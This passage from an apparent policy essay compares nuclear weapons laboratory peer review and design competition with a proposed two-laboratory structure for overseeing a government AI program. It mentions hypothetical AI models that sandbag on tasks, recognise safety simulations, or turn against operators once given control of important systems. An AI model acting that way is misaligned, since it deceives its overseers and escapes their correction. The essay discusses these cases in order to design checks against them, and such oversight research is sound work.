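In 1996 and 1997 two separate teams each reexamined an entire warhead, the W76. Officials later replaced this approach with smaller reviews that seemed less cumbersome. The most important of these is the Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process, which the directors of the two laboratories and NNSA started in 2008. It has six steps:

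1. The director responsible for a warhead chooses questions about its safety, reliability and effectiveness.
2. The other laboratory forms a team to answer them.
3. The team builds its own computer model of the warhead, which has to reproduce the results of past tests.
4. The team simulates the warhead's performance with its own codes and compares the results with the military's requirements.
5. The team reports directly to the director who asked the questions, and that director's own designers respond.
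6. The director uses both the report and the response in writing an annual letter on the state of the weapons.

Current and former directors told the National Academies committee that the process works because it has no winner or loser. The results go only to the director, and no funding depends on them, so reviewers have little reason to exaggerate a fault and designers can admit one at less risk. Both teams learn about the weapon, and if a problem appears later, both laboratories already have working models of the weapon.

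The low stakes also have a drawback, since reviewers who gain nothing by finding a serious flaw may not search as hard as the paid advocates in Dewatripont and Tirole's model. A director who chooses the questions can easily leave out the one that matters, because people don't usually ask about a danger they haven't noticed. If an AI program copied this process, its safety board should be able to add questions and read the answers.

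### The Reliable Replacement Warhead

In the 2000s the laboratories competed to design a warhead that would be highly reliable, relatively easy to manufacture, and possible to certify without a nuclear test. Each team criticized the other's design at a large meeting in front of officials from the Defense Department and NNSA. The reviews led to substantive improvements in both designs, which is good evidence that competing experts find things the designers missed.

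They also caused resentment at both laboratories and a mistrust of NNSA that persisted in 2015. The designers had no chance to answer the criticism among themselves before their customers heard it. Congress then canceled the program before either team built a prototype, so nobody found out whether the designs were practical.

The National Academies committee still wanted more competition. No full design contest had taken place since 1992, and the committee proposed holding one about every five years, each ending with a prototype that would never enter service. NNSA would publish its criteria in advance, and the engineers would discuss each other's criticisms before presenting anything to outsiders.

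An AI program could adopt the same order. Reviewers from one laboratory would send their findings to the builders at the other, who would have perhaps a week to reply. The findings and the reply would then go to the board. Without a deadline and a guarantee that the board will read both, the laboratories could use private discussion to bury a flaw.

### What outsiders noticed

Sandia's staff once made a mathematical error in work on a safety signal in the system that arms and fires a weapon, and the laboratory's internal reviews missed it. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, who had not worked on weapons systems, found the error, and the US Air Force made changes to reduce the problem. In another case, Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about how much the aging of plutonium mattered. Someone with experience of nuclear fuel but not weapons suggested a better way to study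 it, and both laboratories adopted the method.

These cases suggest that a different background can matter more than expertise in the same job, which supports appointing outsiders to a board. But no other American lab does all the same work as Sandia, so Sandia's error doesn't show that a peer lab would have missed it. The reviewer who caught the error also came from another country's weapons program, which had its own staff and methods. A consolidated AI program might get similar help from an ally's experts if it let them review its work.

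The committee found few cases in which peer review had caused a major change of course. It thought that the designers were usually right and that they caught many of their own mistakes while preparing for a review. It also looked for problems that peer review had missed and found no clear examples. This isn't very reassuring. The laboratories supplied many of the committee's cases, and nobody has exploded one of the warheads since 1992, so the laboratories could still share a mistake that nobody has found.

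*National Academies Study on Peer Review and Design Competition* (2016), the record of a House Armed Services Committee hearing on the report, gives another reason for some caution. Representative Jim Cooper asked whether any of the report's authors had contracts with the two nuclear design laboratories. The committee's chairs described the academies' rules on conflicts of interest but did not answer yes or no.

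### Dividing the computers

*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) recommends parallel projects most strongly when the desired advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. Frontier AI meets the first two conditions. Small experimental models are also cheap, but a second full-size training run may cost as much as the first.

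Suppose a program's computing power doubles every six months and all of it goes into training one model. The table shows how long each laboratory would have to wait after a split to have the computing power an undivided program would have today.

| Division of computing power | Delay for the larger laboratory | Delay for the smaller laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 80–20 | 2 months | 14 months |
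| 90–10 | 1 month | 20 months |

Leaders who fear a foreign competitor may find six months unacceptable. But they could also compare a divided program with the separate companies that came before it. If four companies of equal size merged and officials divided the result into two laboratories, each laboratory would have twice the computing power of any one of the original companies.

An unequal split costs less but leaves the smaller laboratory's own models about a year behind the larger one's. Those models would be a poor basis for comparison, because the larger laboratory's managers could attribute any difference in behavior to the difference in size. The smaller laboratory could still be a good reviewer, since testing a finished AI model takes far less computing power than training one. Livermore, similarly, can assess a Los Alamos warhead without building it. The smaller laboratory would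 need a copy of the model itself, the right to retrain it for tests, and enough experience with its own models to know what to look for.

### Would the laboratories stay different?

The Department of Energy has encouraged Los Alamos and Livermore to cooperate, including by sharing codes and methods of analysis. Many staff have also moved from one to the other. Some observers told the National Academies committee that this could erode the laboratories' independence. The committee recommended that the laboratories keep using different methods and that their directors watch who sits on review panels.

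Cooper also asked about the danger of having the same people on both laboratories' boards. The chairs replied that the laboratories would stay independent as long as each director was vigilant. That is weak protection, since the directors would answer to those boards. Sandia's experience is also a warning. In the 1990s Sandia relied on its New Mexico and California sites to review each other independently, but by 2015 the California site's work was part of a program spread across both sites.

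Successful checking can also make laboratories more alike. Los Alamos and Livermore resolved some long-standing disagreements about plutonium by comparing their approaches with the data. Their simulations presumably improved, but the two laboratories then had fewer differences that might expose the next mistake.

This pressure would be stronger in an AI program. If one laboratory found a much better way to train models, the program's head would want the other to use it at once, and software is easy to copy. Models from the same company already make the same mistakes about as often as models from different companies do, so common ownership might not make the models much less varied. It may do more to reduce the variety in what people decide to test. The program could let both laboratories share training methods and urgent warnings while keeping their safety tests and monitoring systems separate.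 Each would then run its own tests on a new model before seeing the other's results.

### Who would settle a disagreement?

At the hearing, committee co-chair Paul Peercy said that the two weapons laboratories' models give different answers, "so the question is, which one is right?" He argued for prototypes, saying that calculations alone can't answer that question. His co-chair, Jill Dahlburg, added that physicists who don't compare their work with experiments can easily delude themselves.

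AI researchers have an advantage here because they can run a model as often as they like. In the sandbagging example, the second laboratory or a red team could end the argument by getting the model to do a task it had failed. If neither succeeded, the builders still could not be sure that the model lacked the ability.

Other disagreements would be more like those over untested warheads. Suppose one laboratory predicts that a model will turn against its operators once it controls important systems, and the other disagrees. Handing over the systems would settle the question, but the check is supposed to prevent that. Safer simulations may not settle it if the model can recognize them.

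In the nuclear process, the director responsible for a warhead weighs the two opinions. An AI laboratory's director would have a strong interest in using the model, so a board with a veto should decide instead. The second laboratory could make that veto more effective. In the earlier example of formal and real authority, the board knew enough to judge for itself in 30 percent of cases. If the second laboratory's report gave it enough information in half of the remaining cases, that figure would rise to 65 percent, as long as the two laboratories didn't miss the same problems.

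### Would the laboratories race each other?

Teams inside a single project might race, as Forethought warned. Two laboratories with equal resources would probably be close enough for the dangers in the race model to apply. If the program used only the better AI model and cut the other laboratory's budget, staff would have much the same reasons to shorten their tests as staff at competing companies.

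A single owner can reduce those reasons in ways that a market can't. It could guarantee both laboratories' budgets for several years, use models from both, and make both wait for the same safety checks. Separate companies might need a change in antitrust law before they could agree to all of that.

If the program removed every reward, staff at the two laboratories might learn to go easy on each other, because each laboratory would regularly review the other. The program could instead give no bonus for finishing first and a substantial one for finding a confirmed flaw in the other laboratory's model. Planting flaws in the models would show whether reviewers were holding back. Neither measure would help much if the program's head wanted both laboratories to hurry.

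### Separate teams in one laboratory

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes separate teams for each line of safety research. This would cost much less than a second laboratory, and it follows Nelson's advice to try several approaches while the work is still inexpensive.

Teams working on different problems would do less to catch each other's mistakes. If the interpretability team (which studies what happens inside a model) made an error, the monitoring team wouldn't necessarily notice.

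The program could improve on this by giving two teams the same question. The National Academies committee recommended something similar for Sandia, where independent teams would take different approaches to high-priority problems and then review each other's work. Two AI teams could separately judge whether a model was sandbagging and write down their answers before comparing them. This would need a few more researchers and some computing power, but no extra training run.

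Under any arrangement, a government would have to keep paying for what looks like duplication. Doran notes that Congress authorized two manufacturers to produce engines for the F-35 fighter, and that the House voted in 2011 to stop funding one of them, largely because of the cost. A law could give a second AI laboratory its own budget and forbid the program's head from merging it with the first. The head would then need Congress's consent to close it, though a determined president might still deny it staff or computers.
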